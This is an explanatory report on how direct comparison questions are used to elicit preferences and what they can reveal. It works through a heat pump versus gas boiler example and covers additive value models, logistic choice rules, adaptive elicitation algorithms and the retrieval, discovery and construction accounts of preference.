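# Direct comparison questions in preference elicitation and the assumption that people understand the trade-offs

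## What a direct comparison question takes for granted

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or recording choices. Governments do it before setting a subsidy, doctors before choosing a treatment, and shops before recommending a product. Companies that train AI models do it on a large scale by showing people two answers and recording which one they pick. Much of this work relies on the direct comparison question, which asks a person to choose between two or more options. The asker treats the choice as evidence of what the person values and often uses it to predict other choices.

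A person's answer to a direct comparison question reflects their preference only if they know how the options differ, what the differences will mean in their own life, and how much of one good thing they would give up for another. Someone who knows none of this can still say "B" just as quickly, and their guess is recorded in the same way as an informed answer.

### Heat pump or gas boiler?

An installer, or perhaps an AI assistant, might ask a household in England with an old gas boiler whether it would prefer a heat pump or a new gas boiler. Governments study this choice too. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Impact of heat pump costs on uptake* (2026), for example, concerns how much people would pay for a heat pump under different upfront and running costs. If the household answers "gas boiler", that may mean it values what a boiler offers above what a heat pump offers,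 but this depends on what the household knew when it answered.

To compare a heat pump with a gas boiler, a household needs to know how each scores on every attribute, meaning every respect in which they differ, such as price or noise. A heat pump uses electricity to draw heat from the air or the ground, and a boiler burns gas. According to UK government guidance, a heat pump needs a hot water cylinder, may need better radiators, is about as loud as a fridge if installed properly, and causes up to 70% less carbon dioxide than a gas boiler over 15 years. Most eligible households in England and Wales can get a £7,500 grant. The consumer organisation Which? says most people will pay more upfront for a first heat pump than for a like-for-like boiler replacement.

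Running costs are harder to know. The government's guidance gives about £1,900 a year for the heat pump and £2,000 for the boiler. Those figures come from a simulation of a well-insulated three-bedroom detached house on a tariff with cheap off-peak electricity. They use prices from July 2023 to July 2024 and assume that the heat pump household no longer pays a standing charge for gas. In a draughtier house or on another tariff, the £100 gap would change, and the boiler could easily be cheaper, so even a household that has read the guidance carefully has to guess its own running costs.

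The household also needed to know what the scores would mean in daily life. For one Which? writer, the specification "requires a cylinder" meant finding room for an object the size of a large fridge-freezer, and the only suitable place was the understairs cupboard, which the writer's household used for storage. Heat pumps also send cooler water to the radiators than boilers do. Tom Halpin, who replaced an oil boiler in 2024, describes radiators that vary from lukewarm to warm and rooms that stay at around 20°C all day. Halpin is head of communications at Ireland's sustainable energy authority, so he has a professional interest in speaking well of heat pumps. His description is still useful, because someone who has only lived with a boiler may well take a lukewarm radiator as a sign of a cold house. A family that is out all day and wants a burst of heat at six o'clock might care less about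 steady warmth than Halpin does.

Even if the household knows all of this, it still faces a trade-off, meaning that it must accept less of one attribute to get more of another. Here, it would get lower emissions and perhaps lower bills, but it would pay the upfront cost and lose the cupboard. To choose, it needs a trade-off rate, which is how much of one attribute it would give up for one more unit of another. For example, it needs to know how many pounds a year it would pay to keep the cupboard, and how many pounds it would pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. An installer can measure the cupboard and estimate the bill, but only the household can supply the rate, and it may never have needed to work one out.

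March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, described rational choice as involving two guesses, one about uncertain future consequences and one about uncertain future preferences. Scores involve the first guess and trade-off rates the second. Daily life involves both, because a household has to guess how warm the radiator will get, which is a consequence, and whether it will mind a year from now, which is a preference.

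People who ask comparison questions seldom need to state these assumptions, but researchers who design elicitation algorithms do, because the mathematics requires it. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes a procedure in which a modeller offers a decision-maker a series of product pairs. Its first assumption is that the person has a single true utility function (a rule that gives every option a number for how much the person wants it) and answers without error. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) posits a "latent, true weight vector" behind a person's trade-offs. The weights are part of an additive value model, which scores an option by multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding the results, so they determine the trade-off rates.

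Researchers have relaxed the assumption that people answer without error. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, for example, discusses a method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that tolerates a limited number of inconsistent answers. This method allows that people sometimes misreport their true weights, but it still assumes that they have true weights.

### Named options and described options

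The heating question above offers two named options, which are presented by label alone, so the person must already know what each involves. A described option comes with its values on the attributes that matter. For example, the same household could choose between the systems using a table that lists the upfront cost, yearly running cost, space, noise and emissions of each.

An option's name can be the heading of its description or one of the attributes listed under it. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?*, give a transport example with a car trip of 20 minutes for 20 yuan, a bus trip of 30 minutes for 0.4 yuan and a subway trip of 15 minutes for 2 yuan. The column headings can be "car", "bus" and "subway", or they can be "Option 1" to "Option 3", with the mode of travel listed in a row. Either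 way, the person is choosing between described options, because the table shows their values. Jin and colleagues point out that a prominent heading may lead people to choose by the name and skim the values, and that moving the name into a row could push them to compare.

Some researchers don't name the options at all. In *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening*, respondents choose between two unnamed tests for bowel cancer that differ on six attributes. These include deaths from the cancer (1, 2 or 3 per 1,000), complications (0, 1 or 2 per 1,000) and preparation, which ranges from nothing to drinking two to four litres and avoiding solid food.

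There are good reasons to name the options in a comparison. *The use of discrete choice experiments to inform health workforce policy*, a review of surveys in which health workers choose between jobs, notes that "rural clinic" against "urban hospital" can feel more realistic than "Job A" against "Job B". Labels also let people respond to qualities that the listed attributes leave out. But researchers then cannot be certain that participants understand a label in the same way they do. One household may associate "heat pump" with helping the climate, and another with the noise from a neighbour's unit. If both say they prefer a gas boiler, their answers look the same even though they were, in effect, answering different questions.

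Describing the options gives people the scores, but they must work out for themselves what the outcomes are like and how to weigh them against each other. Someone may read in a table that 340 people in 1,000 will need a colonoscopy after a positive test and still have no idea what a colonoscopy is like. The table also doesn't show how many colonoscopies they would accept to prevent one death.

Many questions fall somewhere between a bare name and a full description. A description helps only to the extent that it contains values the person didn't already know. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for software developers, explains how the AI model Claude asks users multiple-choice questions. Each option has a label and a description. In the guide's example, the label "Summary" has the description "Brief overview", which adds almost nothing to the label.

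### Other ways of asking

An asker who doubts that the household knows enough can use alternatives, some of which require more precise answers and others less prior knowledge.

With a rating, the person scores one option at a time, for instance by giving the heat pump seven out of ten. With matching, the person fills in the missing value that would make two options equally good: "A gas boiler would cost you £2,000 a year to run. At what yearly cost would a heat pump be just as good?" Matching makes people state the trade-off rate that a direct comparison leaves implicit, but it also leads some people to abandon the form.

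The asker can instead ask how the person will use the product. *Soliciting User Preferences in Conversational Recommender Systems via Usage-related Questions* (Kostric, Balog and Radlinski, 2021) observes that ordinary buyers often cannot say how thick a bicycle's tyres should be or how many gears it needs, though they know they want it for commuting. For heating, the asker might ask, "Is anyone at home during the day?" The asker, rather than the person, must then translate the answer into attributes correctly.

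Another approach is to show people examples and record their reactions. The shopping assistant in OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) shows products as it searches and lets the user mark them "More like this" or "Not interested". People can also criticize a particular attribute, as in Kostric and colleagues' example, "something cheaper". For a heat pump, the best example is probably an afternoon in a house that has one, and the UK government's page points readers to a scheme for visiting owners nearby.

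Finally, the asker can explain before asking. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that the right approach depends on the attribute. A shopper can usually answer a plain question about price or size. They can judge other attributes only after seeing some examples, and for a few, such as the difference between viscose and lyocell fabric, they need a technical explanation before they can form a view. The right approach for a given attribute may also vary between shoppers.

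An AI assistant can use any of these forms when it asks a clarifying question to fill a gap in a request, and it often offers a choice between options. In an example from Anthropic's guide, someone wants help choosing the technology for a mobile app, and Claude might ask about "cross-platform vs native". A professional developer will have an opinion, but a shop owner who wants an app for taking orders may not know that there is a decision to make.

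### Why askers like comparisons

Comparisons are quick to answer and need no numbers. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) calls them the most common type of query in its field because they reduce the user's mental load. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) explain in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* why askers turn to simple inputs, such as a thumbs-up button or a swipe. An asker might want a sophisticated judgment along many dimensions, but people often have neither the time nor the ability to give one.

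The case for comparisons over single ratings is mainly that they are easier to interpret. One person's thumbs-up may mean "excellent" and another's "fine", so an asker who pools ratings is adding up different things. A choice of A over B involves no such scale. *UI-Bench* (2025), which ranks AI tools for designing apps and websites, uses comparisons for this reason and traces the idea to the psychologist Thurstone in 1927. But Goldberger and Rudi note that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and that a comparison contains only relative information, so a person who picks A over B may dislike both.

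Comparisons are also easy to record. In the interface that Anthropic documents, Claude can ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options. For an ordinary choice, the program sends back the label of the option the user picked, which software can act on immediately. If the developer allows it, the user can type a reply instead, and the guide's examples of free text include "i don't know". Users can't give that reply in an interface that offers only buttons, though in the heating case it might be the most informative one available.

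These advantages may be reason enough to use a direct comparison for a choice between two jackets, but they mainly make answers easier to collect and add up. When researchers call a comparison unambiguous, they mean that it is clear which option the person put first, not how the person understood the options. People can also answer without stating a number, but a household that picks the boiler after weighing cupboard space against carbon emissions has still used some trade-off rate, even if it could not say what the rate was.

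### Missing knowledge and missing trade-off rates

There are two separate complaints to make about direct comparison questions, and writers on the subject often run them together.

People often lack the knowledge that a direct comparison question presupposes. Saracay and colleagues raise this problem when they object that designers of AI assistants build for "expert users", who can state their preferences in full if pressed. Their example is a novice buying hiking boots, who can give a size, a budget and a colour but doesn't know that tread depth affects which ground is safe to walk on. The novice may be certain about wanting dry feet and no falls, but unable to tell which of the boots on sale would provide them.

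The other complaint is that even informed people often have no trade-off rate in mind and form one while they answer. This is the construction claim, named after preference construction, which means forming a preference from the information and cues at hand instead of recalling one already held. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, start from the observation that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. A heating engineer who knows every figure for their own house, and has lived with both systems, might never have decided how many pounds a year a cupboard is worth to them.

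*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the human judgments that companies use to train AI models, distinguishes constructed preferences from answers given by people who have no preference and reply only because the task requires it. Such a reply gives no information about what the person values. A constructed preference at least shows which considerations the person was weighing at that moment, though a different wording might have brought others to mind.

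The two claims lead to different predictions. If ignorance is the only problem, good information should change people's answers, and the new answers should stay the same regardless of the question's wording. If people are constructing their trade-off rates, well-informed people's answers should still change when only the wording changes. The test is imperfect because information and experience can also lead to preference discovery, in which a person recognises a preference they already had. A household that comes to like heat pumps after a winter with one might have discovered an existing taste for steady heat or acquired a new one, and an observer may be unable to tell which.

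Saracay and colleagues describe users as "constructing" preferences, but the word can mislead. In their formal model, each user has a target item from the start, and the conversation only makes the user aware of what they want from it. In this report's terms, that is discovery, which supports the knowledge claim more than the construction claim.

If a person lacks knowledge, the asker can supply it by description, example or explanation and then repeat the question. But if the person has no trade-off rate, there is nothing to look up, and they build an answer partly from the asker's wording. *Knowing What You Want* (1988) calls it an "article of faith" among students of judgment that people have reasonably well-defined opinions which careful questioning can bring out, and warns that when they do not, the procedure may shape the values it is supposed to measure. The household with the old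 boiler could well be both unsure what a heat pump would cost to run and undecided about how much it would pay for a warmer hall.

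## What a choice between two options can reveal

When the household with the old heating system answers "gas boiler", an analyst would like to infer the household's trade-off rate from that answer. A small calculation shows how much the analyst can infer and what they first need to know about the household's beliefs.

### The additive value model

An additive value model gives each option a score:

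V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the option's value on one attribute, and each w is the weight the person gives to that attribute. The person should choose the option with the higher score. Doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the choice unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. The ratio of two weights is the trade-off rate between their attributes.

Suppose for now that the household cares only about installation cost and yearly running cost. In this invented example, a heat pump costs 12,000 euros to install and 700 a year to run, and a boiler costs 4,000 and 1,300. If each euro of installation cost has a weight of −1, each euro of yearly running cost has a weight of −k, where k is the number of years of running costs the household counts. A household with k = 5 would pay up to 500 euros today to save 100 a year. It may plan to move in five years, or it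 may care less about later savings.

The heat pump scores −12,000 − 700k and the boiler scores −4,000 − 1,300k. The heat pump scores higher by 600k − 8,000, so the household should choose it when k is above about 13.3.

One answer therefore shows only whether k is above or below 13.3, not by how much. A household that counts two years of running costs and one that counts thirteen would both answer "boiler".

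### How a false belief passes for a preference

Even this modest inference works only if the household knows that the heat pump would save it 600 euros a year. Suppose a household with k = 20 believes the saving is only 300, perhaps because a neighbour has complained about an electricity bill. It values the saving at 20 × 300 = 6,000 euros, less than the extra 8,000 for installation, so it answers "boiler". The analyst, assuming the household knows the true saving, wrongly concludes that k is below 13.3.

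| Household | k | Yearly saving it believes in | Worth of that saving | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and well informed | 20 | 600 | 12,000 | Heat pump |
| Patient but misinformed | 20 | 300 | 6,000 | Boiler |
| Impatient and well informed | 10 | 600 | 6,000 | Boiler |

The misinformed household and the impatient household both answer "boiler", and for both the heat pump falls short by 2,000 euros. An accurate estimate of the bill would change the misinformed household's choice but not the impatient one's. From the answer "boiler", the analyst learns only that k multiplied by the believed saving is less than 8,000, which is not enough to determine both k and the believed saving.

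In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) uses the ultimatum game to show that people with different preferences can make the same choice. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer by combining two aims (to maximise one's own payoff, or to care equally about both players' payoffs) with three beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept a given offer. Four of the six types offer exactly half. Two of those four care only about their own payoff, and offer half because they expect a lower offer to be rejected too often.

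Manski's other example, about education, is closer to the heating case. If young people ignore their own ability when they forecast what a degree will earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings at all. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds this "implausible in the extreme" in many settings, because a teenager forecasting the return on a degree faces the same problem that labour economists still argue about.

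Energy researchers apply the heating calculation to real purchases and usually express the result as an implicit discount rate, the yearly return a buyer would have to demand for the choice to make financial sense. *Making the Implicit Explicit* (Schleich, Gassmann and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a consumer who declines to pay 20 euros more for a device that would save 30 euros over its one-year life, which implies a rate of 50%. For oil heating, it reports published estimates from 14% to 127%. If the savings went on for ever, k would be one divided by the rate, or about 7 at 14% and below 1 at 127%. A household at 127% would refuse to spend 100 euros to save 120 every year. Few people who believed such an offer would turn it down, so the highest estimates probably reflect much more than impatience.

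Schleich and colleagues list other possible causes of a high rate, including fear of risk, inattention, lack of information, lack of capital, and landlords who pay for equipment when their tenants pay the bills. They argue that a high rate alone gives policymakers no guidance because it doesn't identify which of these causes is responsible. Beliefs about heat pumps do seem vague. Which? found that homeowners weigh a concrete upfront cost against ambiguous running costs and doubts about the quality of the installation, and that even some who could afford a heat pump choose not to get one. An analyst who interpreted those refusals as a low k would be assuming that the homeowners had a clear figure for the saving.

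### When further choices help

The obvious remedy is to ask more questions, but whether it works depends on what the analyst varies.

Suppose the analyst keeps asking about "a heat pump" and "a boiler" and lowers the heat pump's price each time. The misinformed household switches when the extra cost of installation drops below 6,000 euros. The analyst divides 6,000 by the true saving of 600 and gets k = 10. More questions of this kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be half the correct figure. The household's answers would also be consistent with each other, so the analyst could not detect the error from them.

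Describing the saving works better. If the analyst says "suppose the heat pump would save you 600 euros a year" and the household accepts this, it answers "heat pump", as a household with k = 20 should. But if the household distrusts installers and mentally halves every promised saving, it will answer as if its k were 10, whatever numbers the analyst tries.

A household that always subtracts a fixed 300 euros from the promised saving is easier to detect. It will pay up to 6,000 extra for a promised saving of 600, and up to 12,000 for a promised saving of 900. The extra 300 euros of saving raises its limit by 6,000, so k must be 20. The analyst can also see that the household always pays 6,000 less than a k of 20 would imply. This gap could come from doubt about the saving or from dislike of something else about heat pumps, such as the lost cupboard, and the analyst can't tell which from these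 answers.

Choosing options that the false belief affects equally also helps. Suppose two heat pumps have identical running costs, but one takes up the cupboard and costs 1,500 euros less. The household's belief about running costs applies equally to both, so its choice shows whether the cupboard is worth more than 1,500 euros to it.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) applies a related idea to AI agents that learn from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. In its example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving by the left edge will reappear on the right, so they prefer the stretch where it moves left. An algorithm that assumes the person knows the layout will infer that they value the left side for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each stretch by the rewards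 collected along the way plus a term for how well the person expects things to go afterwards. Two stretches that end in the same place share that term, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards. They prove that fitting both parts recovers the person's goals even when the expectations are false, provided that all the person's choices fit a single picture of how the future unfolds. The method needs many comparisons, and although it handles false beliefs about what happens after a stretch ends, it would not by itself help with someone who misread what was in the stretch.

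Some beliefs can't be inferred from any number of ordinary choices. Suppose a household would pay at most 500 euros for a backup heater that matters only if the heat pump fails in a cold week. It may think that a failure has a 10% chance and would be as bad as losing 5,000 euros, or that it has a 5% chance and would be as bad as losing 10,000. The expected loss is 500 euros either way, so the household would make the same choices about the heater. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) argues more generally that any belief can be paired with utilities that would produce the same choices. Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice under uncertainty most economists still use, conceded in a letter that the problem was serious, as *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) recounts. The analyst has to either assume that an outcome is worth the same whatever event causes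 it or collect data other than choices.

Manski recommends asking people to state their expectations as probabilities. In the heating case, even simply asking "How much do you think a heat pump would save you each year?" would help. If the household answers 300 and chooses the boiler, the analyst knows that 300k is below 8,000, so k is below 26.7. This conclusion is weaker than "below 13.3", but it is true.

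An analyst can also supply information and see whether people's answers change. In *Effects of building fabric requirements on willingness to adopt a heat pump* (2026), 574 homeowners in Ireland reported whether they intended to get a heat pump as they learned, step by step, about its benefits, its installation costs and the upgrades their own home would need. If someone's answer changes after they read a cost figure, they probably didn't have that figure in mind before.

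### Algorithms that choose the next comparison

Many researchers have built algorithms that choose each comparison based on the previous answers. Most of these algorithms use each answer to rule out the possible weights that are inconsistent with it.

When k is the only unknown, each answer narrows the range it can lie in. Suppose the algorithm starts with a range of 0 to 30. It first describes a heat pump that costs 9,000 euros more than a boiler and saves 600 euros a year, which puts the dividing line at 9,000/600 = 15. A household with k = 20 that accepts these figures picks the heat pump, so the algorithm rules out values below 15. If the saving is then lowered to 400 euros, the line moves to 22.5 and the household picks the boiler. If the extra cost is also lowered to 7,500 euros, the line moves to 18.75 and the household picks the heat pump. After these three answers, k must lie between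 18.75 and 22.5.

With more attributes, the possible weights fill a many-sided solid, and each answer cuts off part of it along a plane. The polyhedral method, which Toubia and colleagues published in the early 2000s, makes each cut near the middle of the solid and across its longest direction, so that either answer removes about half. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, point out that successive cuts can run nearly parallel, so nobody had proved that the solid must shrink to a point. They guarantee that it does by making their cuts in sets at right angles to each other. For five attributes, their formula gives a worst case of 68 questions to reduce the largest possible error to a tenth of its initial limit.

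The guarantee holds only if the person has a single true utility function and answers without error, because each cut is final. For example, the household that halves every promised saving values the first offer at 20 × 300 = 6,000 euros and says "boiler", so the algorithm discards everything above 15, including the true value of 20. The next two lines fall at 7.5 and 11.25, and the household's answers leave k between them. The final range is as narrow as before but does not contain the true value.

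One question can also be harder to answer than another that produces the same cut, because the cut depends only on the differences between the two options. Wei and colleagues note that options scoring (5, 3, 4) and (4, 4, 4) on three attributes produce the same cut as options scoring (7.3, 4.8, 6.1) and (6.3, 5.8, 6.1). They observe that people will find the round numbers easier to compare, while the others may describe real products better.

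Other methods let people reject the question. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (Liao, Lall and colleagues, 2025) deals with databases that list dozens of attributes or more for each house or car. Its algorithm shows two items at a time, described by at most seven attributes under its standard settings, and the user can either pick one or reply that none of the attributes shown matters. The algorithm treats this reply as giving all of those attributes zero weight and drops them. This approach relies on people caring about few attributes. In a survey of 30 people, more than 80% said they had considered at most five when comparing items.

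The reply "This doesn't matter to me" is useful for someone who knows what the attributes are and doesn't care about them, but it's risky for a novice. A buyer of hiking boots who has never heard of tread depth might well choose it, and the algorithm would then ignore tread depth permanently, even though the buyer badly wants not to slip. The method has no reply for "I don't know whether this matters", which calls for the opposite response from the algorithm.

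Liao and colleagues also assume that the user's weights stay fixed and that answers are consistent with them. They instruct users to treat any attribute left out of a question as identical for both items, which people may find hard to do. Weber's *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"*, a response to another paper by Manski, notes that any scenario a researcher describes is bound to be incomplete, and that respondents' expectations about the missing details may affect their preferences. For example, a buyer who sees only the prices of two houses may reasonably suspect that something is wrong with the cheaper one.

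AI assistants can put such questions into ordinary language. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that does this on choices between news articles. A language model proposed ten features that might matter, and a statistical model picked the comparison expected to reveal the most about the user's weights. The language model then phrased the question and wrote an example article for each option. This produced better predictions than using comparisons the language model generated on its own. Open-ended questions, which users answered in their own words, did far better than either kind of comparison.

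### Random mistakes and consistent ones

People misread questions, press the wrong button and change their minds, so many methods allow for error. The usual tool is the logistic choice rule, also called the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in value into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)/s))

When the two options have equal value, the person picks each half the time. As the gap in value grows, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1, at a rate set by s. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes the usual derivation, in which each option's value has a systematic part and a random error drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. Companies that train AI models on people's comparisons commonly use the same choice rule.

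With s at 2,000 euros, the heat pump is ahead by 4,000 euros for the patient, well-informed household in the table, which picks it 88% of the time. The misinformed and impatient households each pick it 27% of the time, because for both of them it is behind by 2,000 euros. An analyst could ask both households the question a thousand times and find no difference between them. Random errors tend to average out because they push answers in both directions, but the misinformed household's error pushes every answer towards the boiler. Under the logistic rule, only a low k can account for that.

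*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) explicitly states the assumption that a person who follows the logistic rule perfectly also estimates the value of every option perfectly, and errs only in acting on those estimates. This describes someone who accidentally selects the wrong option better than it describes a household that has never seen a heat pump bill and so can't estimate the value well.

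Some researchers hope that statistical caution will deal with consistent mistakes as well. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, combine an additive value function with the logistic rule, and keep a probability for every possible set of weights instead of cutting any away. They argue that a person's cognitive biases therefore cannot exclude the true weights from consideration. This is correct, but it offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose the misinformed household answers the heating question ten times and says "boiler" in seven of them. If the analyst began by treating k = 10 and k = 20 as equally likely, the logistic rule now makes k = 10 about 9,000 times as likely. The true value remains in consideration with almost no probability left, and further answers will reduce it further. (The "construction" in the title refers to the analyst building a model.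 Wang and colleagues postulate an "intrinsic preference model" that exists before the first question.)

*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulation with a long series of questions. The simulated investor chooses between gambles and distorts probabilities, as psychologists have found many people do. When the researchers fitted a model that assumed the investor took probabilities at face value, the set of candidate value functions no longer included the true one once the investor had answered 40 questions. With fewer questions, the set was more varied and still included it. The error came from how the model treated probabilities rather than from a false belief about a product, but in both cases the analyst misreads what the person is responding to, and more data reinforces the mistake.

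Checking answers for consistency doesn't solve this either. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) ask people how many times better one option is than another, and stop when the risk of a bad recommendation is low enough. In their simulations, when the method stopped by its own rule, the chance of losing more than 5% of the best option's value was at most 9.5%, against a target of 10%. But their model treats errors as independent from one comparison to the next. If someone rates the heat pump at half its proper worth in every comparison, the answers are perfectly consistent, and the method records the halved value.

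*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a person who cannot distinguish two options of nearly equal value. Forcing a choice produces noise, so the paper describes letting the person call the options incomparable instead. This doesn't solve the misinformed household's problem, because the household thinks the boiler is clearly better and wouldn't give that reply.

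### Matching and swing weighting

In a matching question, the household supplies the missing number: "A heat pump costs 8,000 euros more to install than a boiler. How much would it have to save you each year for the two to be equally good?" A household that values each euro of yearly savings at 20 euros upfront (k = 20) should answer 400, because 20 × 400 = 8,000. The analyst divides 8,000 by 400 to get k exactly, whereas three comparisons gave only a range.

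Matching also prevents the false belief that spoiled the first comparison from affecting the answer. The household names the saving it would require, so it doesn't matter that it thinks a real heat pump would save only 300. Other attributes can still distort the result. If the household would pay 2,000 euros to keep its cupboard, it will ask for a saving of 500, and an analyst who forgot about the cupboard will calculate k as 16.

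*Individual Discount Rates and Energy-Efficient Purchasing*, an article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a survey that asked the same 1,200 American homeowners three such questions. They chose between water heaters that differed in price and efficiency, stated how much they would pay to cut yearly running costs by $10, and said how soon the savings should cover the higher price. Someone who would pay $130 for the $10 cut has, in effect, reported a k of 13. Answers to all three questions were related in the expected direction to separate measures of the homeowners' patience. This suggests that each question partly measures how people value future savings, but it doesn't establish that all three would give the same k for any one person.

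In experiments, people often favour one option in a choice task and the other in a matching task. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) points out that this could happen even if people's preferences were stable, because random error may differ between choices and stated values.

Swing weighting starts from an imaginary option with the worst level of every attribute, here a system that costs 12,000 euros to install and 1,300 a year to run, and takes up the cupboard. The analyst asks which attribute the household would most like to move from its worst level to its best, then which it would move next, until all are ranked. A household with k = 20 that values its cupboard at 2,000 euros should choose running costs first, since a saving of 600 a year is worth 12,000 euros to it. It should then choose the installation cost, where the improvement is worth 8,000 euros,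 and finally the cupboard. The household gives the first improvement 100 points and scores the others against it, which should give about 67 for the installation cost and 17 for the cupboard. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of about 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09.

Swing weighting prevents a common misunderstanding about "importance" by stating the range of each attribute and asking about that range. If an analyst asks whether running costs matter more than installation costs, the household can't give a useful answer without knowing how much each could change. If the two systems' running costs had differed by only 100 euros a year, the improvement would have been worth 2,000 euros, the same as the cupboard, though the household's k would still be 20. The method still relies on people to picture the worst and best levels correctly.

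### Why decision analysts still use comparisons

Comparisons can still reveal trade-offs. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations work through large decisions, have long used choices between fully described options for this purpose. The standard text is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). An analyst following their approach might ask a client to choose between two options that differ on two attributes, then adjust one of the values and ask again until the client finds the options equally good. This series of choices leads to the kind of answer that people must give in a single step in a matching task.

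Keeney and Raiffa also have the analyst check whether an additive model fits the client's preferences. The model requires that the trade-off between two attributes doesn't depend on the level of a third. A household might accept a noisier heat pump in exchange for 500 euros if the unit stood behind the garage, but refuse the same deal if it stood under a bedroom window. Its weight on noise would then depend on the unit's position, and no single set of weights could represent its preferences. An analyst can test for this by repeating the comparison with the unit in each place.

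Used this way, comparisons avoid most of the confusion between beliefs and weights. The client compares invented options whose values are all stated, and the analyst derives the weights from the answers. An engineer then estimates what a real heat pump would cost to run in the client's house. The client doesn't need to know the true saving, and a false belief about it doesn't distort the weights as long as the client accepts the options as described.

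Comparisons can also help when people find abstract questions difficult. Liao and colleagues suggest that someone may be unable to say whether location matters more than floor area in general, but may choose easily between two particular houses. If so, the comparison gives the person something definite to think about, and an analyst in the room can ask for reasons, notice contradictions and return to an earlier answer.

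A pop-up question that offers "heat pump" and "gas boiler" has the same form but lacks the descriptions, the repeated adjustment and the analyst.

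## Three accounts of where a stated preference comes from

An analyst who works out a household's k, the number of years of running costs it counts, assumes that the household had a k before anyone asked. Many psychologists doubt this. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) introduces the disagreement with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them".

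Slovic takes the story of the three umpires from Tversky and Thaler, who match each umpire to a view of preferences. One view is that people know what they want as directly as they know the multiplication table. Another is that preferences, like body temperature, exist whether or not anyone measures them correctly. The third is that people form their preferences while answering.

### Retrieval, discovery and construction

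On the retrieval account, people answer a comparison question by looking up a preference they already hold. Economists have traditionally assumed this, and Slovic traces the assumption to early theories of choice, in which a person knows every available action and its consequences, notices the smallest difference between options and can rank them all. The ranking must also stay the same across different descriptions of the options and ways of asking about them, just as a stone that outweighs another on a pan balance also outweighs it on a sliding scale. A household with k = 20 would therefore show a k of 20 in a direct comparison, a matching question or swing weighting. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, note that economists also judge what is good for people by whether it satisfies these preferences, so the assumption affects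 advice as well as prediction.

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis", which holds that people have underlying preferences but don't always act on them. According to Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Plott accepted that biases can influence people in unfamiliar tasks, but thought that with enough experience and enough at stake, their choices come to reflect stable preferences. Braga and Starmer's *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (2005) applies this to surveys, where odd answers may be errors in what people state and leave the standard theory intact.

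*Preference Discovery*, a working paper in economics, separates learning about objective circumstances from learning about one's own tastes, both of which can come from experience. A household learns a fact about heat pumps when it opens its first winter electricity bill, and learns about its own tastes if it also notices that nobody misses the old burst of heat at six o'clock.

On the construction account, people often have no existing preference to look up or uncover. Slovic argues that people have no "master list" of preferences for important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, so they build their preferences on the spot. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992), in *Behavioral Decision Research*, treat beliefs as constructed too. A household might work out both its k and its guess about next year's bill during the installer's visit.

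These accounts lead to different predictions about what will change a person's answer.

| Account | Only the wording changes | The person gains experience | The person gets accurate information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The answer stays the same | The answer changes only if experience corrects a false belief | The answer may change, but the trade-off rates do not |
| Discovery | The answer may change at first, but less and less with practice | The answer settles on what the person wanted all along | The person learns the facts but may still not know their own tastes |
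| Construction | The answer may change even if the person is well informed | The answer may settle, but where it settles depends partly on the experience | The answer may change, and the order and format of the information may matter |

The predictions about wording hold only when the new wording carries no new information. If an installer adds that most of the neighbours chose heat pumps, the household has new information and could reasonably change its answer without changing any trade-off rate.

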